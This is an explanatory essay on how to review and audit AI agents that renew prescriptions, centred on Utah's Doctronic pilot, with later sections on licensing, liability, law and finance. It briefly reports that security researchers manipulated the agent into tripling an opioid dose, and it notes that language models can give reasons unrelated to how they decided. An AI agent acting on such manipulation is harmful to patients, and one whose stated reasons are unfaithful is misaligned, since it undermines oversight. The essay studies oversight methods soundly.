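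The grades were unreliable. Bender and colleagues (2012) gave 21 radiologists 25 cases that their department had recorded as discrepancies. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.11. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. Departments could also use the scores to decide whether a doctor was fit to keep working, which made people reluctant to give colleagues bad scores. A department with very few recorded errors could therefore have excellent radiologists or reviewers who were reluctant to mark them down.

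In *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement* (2017), Larson and colleagues argued for replacing the scores with "peer learning". Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including misses and impressive catches, and the department discusses them without grading anyone. The American College of Radiology now accepts this as an alternative to scoring when it accredits departments.

People speak more openly about a mistake when it isn't scored, and a good discussion can uncover causes that a score would not show, such as a confusing display or a missing earlier scan. The department also spends less time on cases where everyone agrees. But because radiologists choose which cases to submit, the department can no longer estimate an error rate or tell whether it is rising. A dangerous radiologist may also go unnoticed if nobody submits her cases, so the department needs a separate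 way to check competence.

An operator can score an AI agent's errors freely because the agent has no career to protect. Its human reviewers do have careers at stake, so they should be able to discuss the errors they missed without penalty. Someone outside their team should measure the share of errors they catch, and should be independent of the operator for the same reasons as any other auditor.

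### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work since 2015.

To test the review of an AI agent that prescribes drugs, the tester could copy old files, remove the patients' identities and change one detail in each so that the agent's decision becomes wrong. A doctor outside the review team should confirm that the decision is wrong. The tester then adds the files to the reviewers' ordinary queue. If a reviewer approves one, the software has to stop the prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.

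The planted errors should cover the different ways an agent can fail. The Financial Reporting Council sorts language model defects into five types, which would suit this purpose. The table shows invented results for 40 planted errors, eight of each type.

| Type of defect | Planted example | Caught, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | The agent cites a blood test that the patient never had | 7 |
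| Omission | The summary leaves out an allergy | 4 |
| Distortion | "Severe dizziness" becomes "mild dizziness" | 5 |
| Faulty reasoning | The agent treats a two-year-old blood pressure reading as current | 5 |
| Inconsistency | The summary gives a dose of 5 mg, the prescription 50 mg | 7 |

The reviewers caught 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 55% to 82%. If the reviewers checked all 20,000 daily decisions of an agent with a 1% error rate, they would miss about 60 of the 200 errors each day at that catch rate, or between 36 and 90 across the confidence interval.

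This interval may be precise enough. In the earlier example, prior review cost $65 a case. It would save $110 a case at a catch rate of 55% and $164 at 82%, so it is worth buying at either end of the interval. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take about 320 planted errors. The results for each type of error are much less certain. Catching four of eight omissions is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 22% to 78%, so omissions should be tested with a larger sample before anyone retrains the reviewers.

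Planting too many errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers check 4,000 cases a day, the tester could plant four errors a day for two working weeks, 40 in all. Reading them would take under seven hours in total. Making them realistic is likely to take more work, as the FBI found when it tried to prepare decoy fingerprints.

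Reviewers who reject everything would catch all 40, so the test also needs cases where the agent is known to be right. In the cost example, wrongly overriding 0.6% of good decisions could cancel the benefit of review. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 500 good cases with no wrong overrides.

The same test works for an AI reviewer, and at the Kenyan price of $0.04 a case, checking a thousand planted errors would cost $40. The operator should keep the test cases out of the reviewer's training and instructions, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. Planted errors include only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a bigger test cannot fix this. Adding the agent's confirmed past errors makes the test more realistic.

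### Sending the same cases to two reviewers

A second reviewer can help estimate how many real errors the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 4,000 cases, and a third person confirms which of their findings are real. Of the confirmed errors, the first reviewer found 30 and the second found 24, including 18 that both found. The first reviewer caught 18 of the 24 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 75%.

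If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated:

estimated total errors = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / errors both found

That gives 30 × 24 / 18, or 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 36, so both missed about four. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many of the animals they catch were tagged in an earlier catch.

The estimate is too low if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and it omits any kind of error that neither can detect. The reviewers should therefore be as different as possible.

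### Review times, override rates and outcomes

Review software can record review times and overrides at almost no cost. These figures can help identify where to look for problems, but they can't prove that a review works.

An operator needs to know what override rate to expect before it can interpret the actual rate. With the figures in the cost example, it should expect reviewers to override about 0.7% of all decisions: 0.6% to correct errors and 0.1% by mistake. At that rate, a doctor who reviews 48 cases a day has a 19% chance of making no overrides in a five-day week, so one such week is unremarkable. The chance falls to about one in 850 over 20 working days, so someone should investigate if that happens.

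The time spent on each case should also be compared with the time needed to read the file. A thousand-word file takes about four minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds has not read it. Average times can hide hasty reviews, because a few long reviews make up for many short ones. It's more useful to look at the fastest tenth of reviews, and at whether reviews get shorter towards the end of a shift. The software could also record which documents the reviewer opened.

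Later outcomes are the most meaningful check because the review is supposed to protect patients' health. The operator could look at patients who went to hospital soon after a renewal and ask whether the reviewer should have stopped the renewal. But, as the Utah example showed, bad outcomes are too rare to show quickly whether the review works, and many are unrelated to the decision.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan and colleagues (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points. The person re-reading the file should therefore not know what happened to the patient, and should also receive similar files from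 patients who stayed well.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the operator should check before blaming the reviewers.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The agent rarely makes mistakes | Plant errors in the queue |
| Reviews that last seconds | The cases are very simple | Compare the time with the length of the file, and see which documents the reviewer opened |
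| One reviewer overrides far less often than the others | She gets easier cases | Give several reviewers the same cases |
| Findings that never change the system | The findings were trivial, or the reviewers were wrong | Run the cases behind past findings through the current version of the agent |

A review isn't fully working if the same errors keep recurring, which is easy to miss when reviewers are catching plenty of them. If reviewers correct the same misread label every week but nobody repairs the software that reads it, the review protects those patients but not the ones whose cases reviewers miss or never see. The operator should record what it changed after each confirmed error and whether the error came back.

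American audit regulation sets a deadline for such repairs. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private at first, but can publish them if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to act. A year is far too long for an AI agent, which at 20,000 decisions a day would make 7.3 million more before the deadline. A contract should allow days for a dangerous fault and perhaps a month for a minor one.

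## Should AI agents face the same scrutiny as professionals?

Professionals face uneven scrutiny. Auditors check a listed company's accounts every year, but a doctor who approves forty refill requests between appointments may never have those approvals reviewed. "The same scrutiny" could mean the checks that a profession's rules describe or the ones its members actually get. Much of the argument over Utah's prescription pilot is about which standard an AI agent should meet.

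### Doctors' objections to the Utah pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, because the dose may need changing, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the pilot only after it went live, and wanted people with medical training to review such proposals beforehand.

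The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reminded the board that its role is advisory. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and invited the board to examine the results and comment on later proposals. The board's chair, Alan Smith, complained to the Associated Press that officials had effectively given the board no say, according to ABC News.

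The state had a good answer to the call for suspension, since a doctor was checking every renewal in the pilot's first phase. But the board also objected to automatic renewals, which are the pilot's purpose, and those checks don't address that objection. The board's argument has a gap too, because it doesn't compare the agent with the way patients get refills now. If every refill needs a proper reassessment, many ordinary refills fall short as well.

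Neither side is neutral. The 11 signatories are doctors and physician assistants, whose work such agents could take over. The state says it has no interest beyond finding the best policy, but the office that approved the pilot also decides whether it continues.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), an association of internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair. It pointed out that a high rate of agreement with doctors does not prove safety. Evaluators should also look for wrongful refusals, worse results for some groups of patients, and important problems that the agent misses.

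Requiring peer-reviewed evidence about an AI agent's decisions before it handles prescription renewals alone holds it to a higher standard than a doctor, who needs no such evidence about her own decisions. However, the doctor has passed years of examinations and supervised work covering far more than renewals. She therefore has a good chance of responding sensibly when a patient mentions something that no guideline covers. It is fair to ask for more direct evidence about an agent without that background.

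The College also believes that AI should support doctors' decisions and not replace them. If that is a fixed principle, no evidence could justify automatic renewals, so the College's request for more evidence is irrelevant.

### Repeated errors and the lack of discipline

One argument for stricter review is that every copy of an agent makes the same mistakes. This can make the total harm less predictable, though not necessarily higher on average. Suppose 1,000 doctors treat 100 patients each, and each doctor has a 10% chance of a blind spot that harms 2% of her patients. About 100 doctors will have the blind spot, and they will harm about 200 patients in total. If copies of a single agent with the same 10% chance treat all 100,000 patients, the expected number harmed is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or about 2,000.

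But testing the agent is far more valuable than testing a doctor. If an examination detects the blind spot 80% of the time, giving it to the agent spares 160 patients on average, compared with 0.16 for one doctor, so it would be worth spending up to 1,000 times as much to test the agent. The repetition of errors is therefore a strong argument for requiring tests before release and after every update, but a weaker one for having a person read every decision.

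An agent also needs some tests that no doctor takes. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that, within weeks of the launch, security researchers manipulated Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's opioid dose. The Utah pilot excludes opioids, but a similar trick might work with a drug that the pilot includes.

Another argument is that nobody can discipline an agent. A medical board can restrict a doctor's practice or take away her licence, which gives her a personal reason to be careful. An agent has no career to lose, but its developer has a business to protect, and Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

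The threat of suspension becomes less believable as an AI service grows. A suspended doctor's 100 patients can see her colleagues, but if 100,000 people lose their AI agent on the same day, many may run out of medicine. A regulator might therefore hesitate to suspend the agent even after a serious error. Before the service grows that large, the regulator should require the operator to arrange a fallback, such as an agreement with clinics that can take over urgent prescription renewals.

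### The case for equal treatment

The best-known argument for equal treatment comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which objected that requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full health records would hold the agent "to a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Besides pharmacists and busy clinics, the office cited emergency departments, which often prescribe without full records, and telehealth companies, which refill prescriptions for patients their doctors have never met.

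The principle behind this is sound. If an agent made fewer mistakes than the clinic a patient would otherwise use, withholding it until it was nearly perfect would leave her with worse care.

The office conceded that its comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and measure her blood pressure, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but an agent that exchanges text messages can do none of this. The missing history also matters more in chronic disease, because the right dose can depend on how the patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed over months.

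The pharmacist is an especially weak comparison because an emergency refill is a stopgap for someone whose prescriber is unavailable, whereas the agent could become a patient's usual source of renewals. A busy clinic also has an excuse for skipping checks, but an agent can ask every patient about her last blood test with almost no extra effort. Where an agent can easily do a better check, it should be held to a higher standard than a hurried doctor.

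The office admitted that there is little precise national data on how carefully clinics review refills. Evaluators could find out how careful they are by mixing ordinary clinic refills with the agent's and asking doctors to judge them without knowing which were which. They would need about 1,640 of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% rate of questionable renewals from a 12% rate.

### When more checking harms patients

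Some AI decisions may deserve less review than professionals' decisions are supposed to get, because delay and lost access also harm people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. Some of those patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects, so easier prescription renewals could prevent only some of the deaths.

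Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI agent to renew a prescription, and 22% of them have no regular doctor. If a stricter rule made the agent require records or an appointment, and half of those 220 people gave up, 110 would go without their medicine. If that seriously harmed 1% of them, the rule would harm about one person. Suppose also that, without full records, the agent would make serious errors for 0.5% of the other 890 patients, or four to five people. The rule would have to prevent about a quarter of those errors to do more good than harm.

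The risk of a wrong refill decision depends more on the specific drug than on the average across drugs. Missing a month of cholesterol tablets rarely does much damage, but suddenly stopping clopidogrel soon after getting a heart stent can cause a heart attack. Renewing it for someone who has started bleeding is also dangerous. For drugs like this, a short supply until the patient sees a doctor is safer than a refusal or an automatic 90-day refill.

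Strict eligibility rules can also exclude the people who need a service most. PYMNTS describes a second Utah pilot, approved in April, in which an agent from Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. Utah's AI office says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. But the agent accepts only stable patients who have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. These limits make mistakes less likely but exclude anyone who cannot find a psychiatrist.

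Another argument for lighter review is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can make its decisions worse by overriding them. This could justify dropping prior review of low-risk renewals. But the operator can only know that the agent is more accurate if someone independent has tested it, so the whole system needs stricter testing before individual decisions receive lighter review.

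### Licensing an agent as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks agents should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. The table shows how the main parts of a doctor's licence might apply to an agent.

| Part of a doctor's licence | Possible equivalent for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
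|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Secret test cases chosen by an independent body | A doctor who passes has usually learned much that the test leaves out; an agent may not have |
| Supervised training | Doctors review every decision for a fixed number of cases | The experience may not apply to an altered version |
| Limits on practice | A list of permitted drugs and actions | The developer can add abilities in an update |
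| Licence renewal | New tests after each important change | A doctor changes slowly, but an agent can change every week |
| Discipline | Fines for the operator, or suspension of the agent | Suspension affects every patient at once |

Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would license AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, and PYMNTS reports that both proposals require audits. Neither had become law by July 2026, after the regular legislative sessions had ended, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them in 2027. The audits would be much less useful if each company could choose and pay its own auditor.

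The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI agents as physicians in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, asked the organisation to draft model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA represents doctors who would compete with such agents, so its opposition deserves the same caution as a developer's enthusiasm.

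A better objection is that a licence can cover more than anyone has tested. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns that approved tools can gain new functions that nobody examines. ABC News reports that Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, already hopes its AI will order tests and analyse the results. An agent that renews prescriptions well may be poor at choosing blood tests. A licence should therefore list the permitted actions and exclude any other action until the agent passes a separate test for it.

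Licensing also raises the question of whether states or the federal government should oversee AI agents. In the United States, states oversee medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical technology. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. PYMNTS reports that the FDA plans to leave AI prescription tools largely alone for now. If the FDA treats an agent as a practitioner and a state assumes that the FDA will test the software, both may fail to examine it seriously.

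### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA opposes licensing AI agents but does not rule out their doing clinical work. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, says the principle behind the association's October 2026 framework is that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Vaidya summarises the framework's four questions as covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The table shows how these topics and the requirement for evidence apply to Utah's renewal agent.

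| Topic | While a doctor reviews every renewal | After doctors move to monthly samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Renewing listed drugs, but not starting drugs or changing treatment | The same |
| Situations | Routine cases, with escalation of unclear or risky ones | The same, but doctors see few of the cases the agent thinks are routine |
| Evidence | Agreement with the company's own doctors | The state would need independent evidence about missed problems and harm to patients |
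| Accountability | A doctor authorises each renewal | The company, if its agreement with the state and its terms of service make this clear |

The tasks are the same in both columns, but the evidence and accountability must differ. A regulator that answers these questions only once, before launch, will miss that difference.

In June, the AMA also adopted a policy to push for audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care. It wants an audit every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. The same rule would suit an agent that prescribes, whether an insurer, a hospital or a group of doctors runs it.

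### Who is liable when a reviewed decision causes harm

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warns that AI is entering clinics faster than malpractice law can adapt. Muoio's *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026) reports that on 29 October the AMA published a second framework on how different parties should share responsibility for clinical AI's decisions and failures. For now, much about liability depends on rules that courts developed for people and ordinary products.

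A doctor is generally liable if her care falls below that of a reasonably careful colleague and injures the patient, and her employer is usually liable too. If an AI agent was involved, the patient may also be able to sue its operator for running it carelessly or its developer for selling a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. It will expressly count as one in the European Union under new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

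Nobody can sue an AI agent itself. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

Companies can still try to avoid liability through their contracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about the pilot's renewals. Under the original terms, an injured patient would have a strong reason to sue the doctor who signed the renewal instead of the company.

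That doctor may have had little chance of preventing the injury. At two minutes a case, she reviews 240 cases in an eight-hour day, or 48,000 in 200 working days. If the agent is wrong in 1% of them and she catches 60% of the errors, she will approve about 190 bad decisions a year. She could face a lawsuit over any of them, even if she performs exactly as the operator expected.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also blamed its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. The driver was at fault, but Uber had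 given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly.

Liability can also make a reviewer worse at her job. Medical Economics suggests that the standard of reasonable care may come to include AI. If so, a doctor could be sued for overriding an agent's correct recommendation. A reviewer who fears this may approve decisions she doubts, because she can at least point out that they matched the agent's recommendations.

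A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The reviewer should answer for mistakes she could reasonably have noticed with the time and records she had, and for approving files she never opened. The operator sets the caseload and decides which records she sees, so it should pay for most other mistakes and insure her. It could recover the cost of faults in the model from the developer. Reviewers should also be able to slow or stop the queue without penalty, since otherwise they would be held responsible for work they don't have much power to control.

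### What patients want

In November 2026, Gallup found that over half of American adults are comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician can review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that doctors were less comfortable than patients.

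Other surveys seem more negative. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. In a poll of 1,000 adults for Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. These results don't necessarily conflict with Gallup's, because people may accept an AI decision that a doctor can overrule but not want a doctor who depends on the AI.

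The surveys are less useful for deciding how much review is enough. In the last phase of Utah's plan, doctors would read only a small sample of renewals, after the drugs had gone out, but a patient who hears that a doctor can override the agent may assume that a doctor will read her case. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important for providers to tell patients when they use AI. Patients should also learn whether anyone will check the decision before it takes effect.

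Public opinion cannot show which arrangement is safer. Some people may prefer a doctor even where the agent makes fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to offer a choice. The Utah Department of Commerce says that patients and pharmacists in the pilot can always ask for a doctor's review. This option is of little use if the doctor takes a week to respond, so the state should publish the waiting times.

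### How far the arguments apply to law and finance

In medicine, evaluators can often find out later whether a decision was right, for example by checking whether a patient started bleeding. Many legal disputes have no similar test. If two judges read a vague contract differently, no later evidence will show which reading was correct. It is therefore harder to justify lighter review of a legal agent by showing that it is more accurate than a judge.

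Besides reaching the right result, courts normally have to give public reasons. These let the losing side see why it lost, give an appeal court something to examine and help other people understand the law. A language model can write persuasive reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Judges sometimes do this too, but a judge is publicly answerable for the reasons she signs. There is a strong case for requiring a human judge in a public court to work through the dispute herself, even if an agent's drafts are usually good.

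The case for equal scrutiny is weaker in arbitration, where both sides have agreed to a private process and given up most of their rights of appeal. If two construction companies want a cheaper ruling with less human involvement, and both understand what they are giving up, they should be free to choose it, unlike a debtor sued by a company in public court, who hasn't agreed to such a process.

Giving AI agents the same scrutiny as lawyers can be a particularly poor standard for debt claims, which courts often grant with little examination when the debtor doesn't reply. This does limited harm while each claim takes a lawyer's time to prepare. Software that meets the same low standard could file thousands of claims a day, and many more people could end up owing money because of a mistake.

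In finance, an error can spread quickly. In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On 1 August the old software on that server made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes, which cost Knight more than $460 million. A human trader would probably have needed far longer to lose so much. Nobody could have reviewed the trades one by one, so trading systems need a second check before each software change and automatic limits that stop the trading.

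Financial agents can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse only 1 in 1,000 of the creditworthy people who apply to each of them. If the banks use the same model and it makes the same errors, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Each bank's agent might be as accurate as the loan officers it replaced, so a regulator who compared each agent only with its own bank's staff would find nothing wrong. The regulator also needs to know how many banks rely on the same model, and to test whether they refuse the same people.
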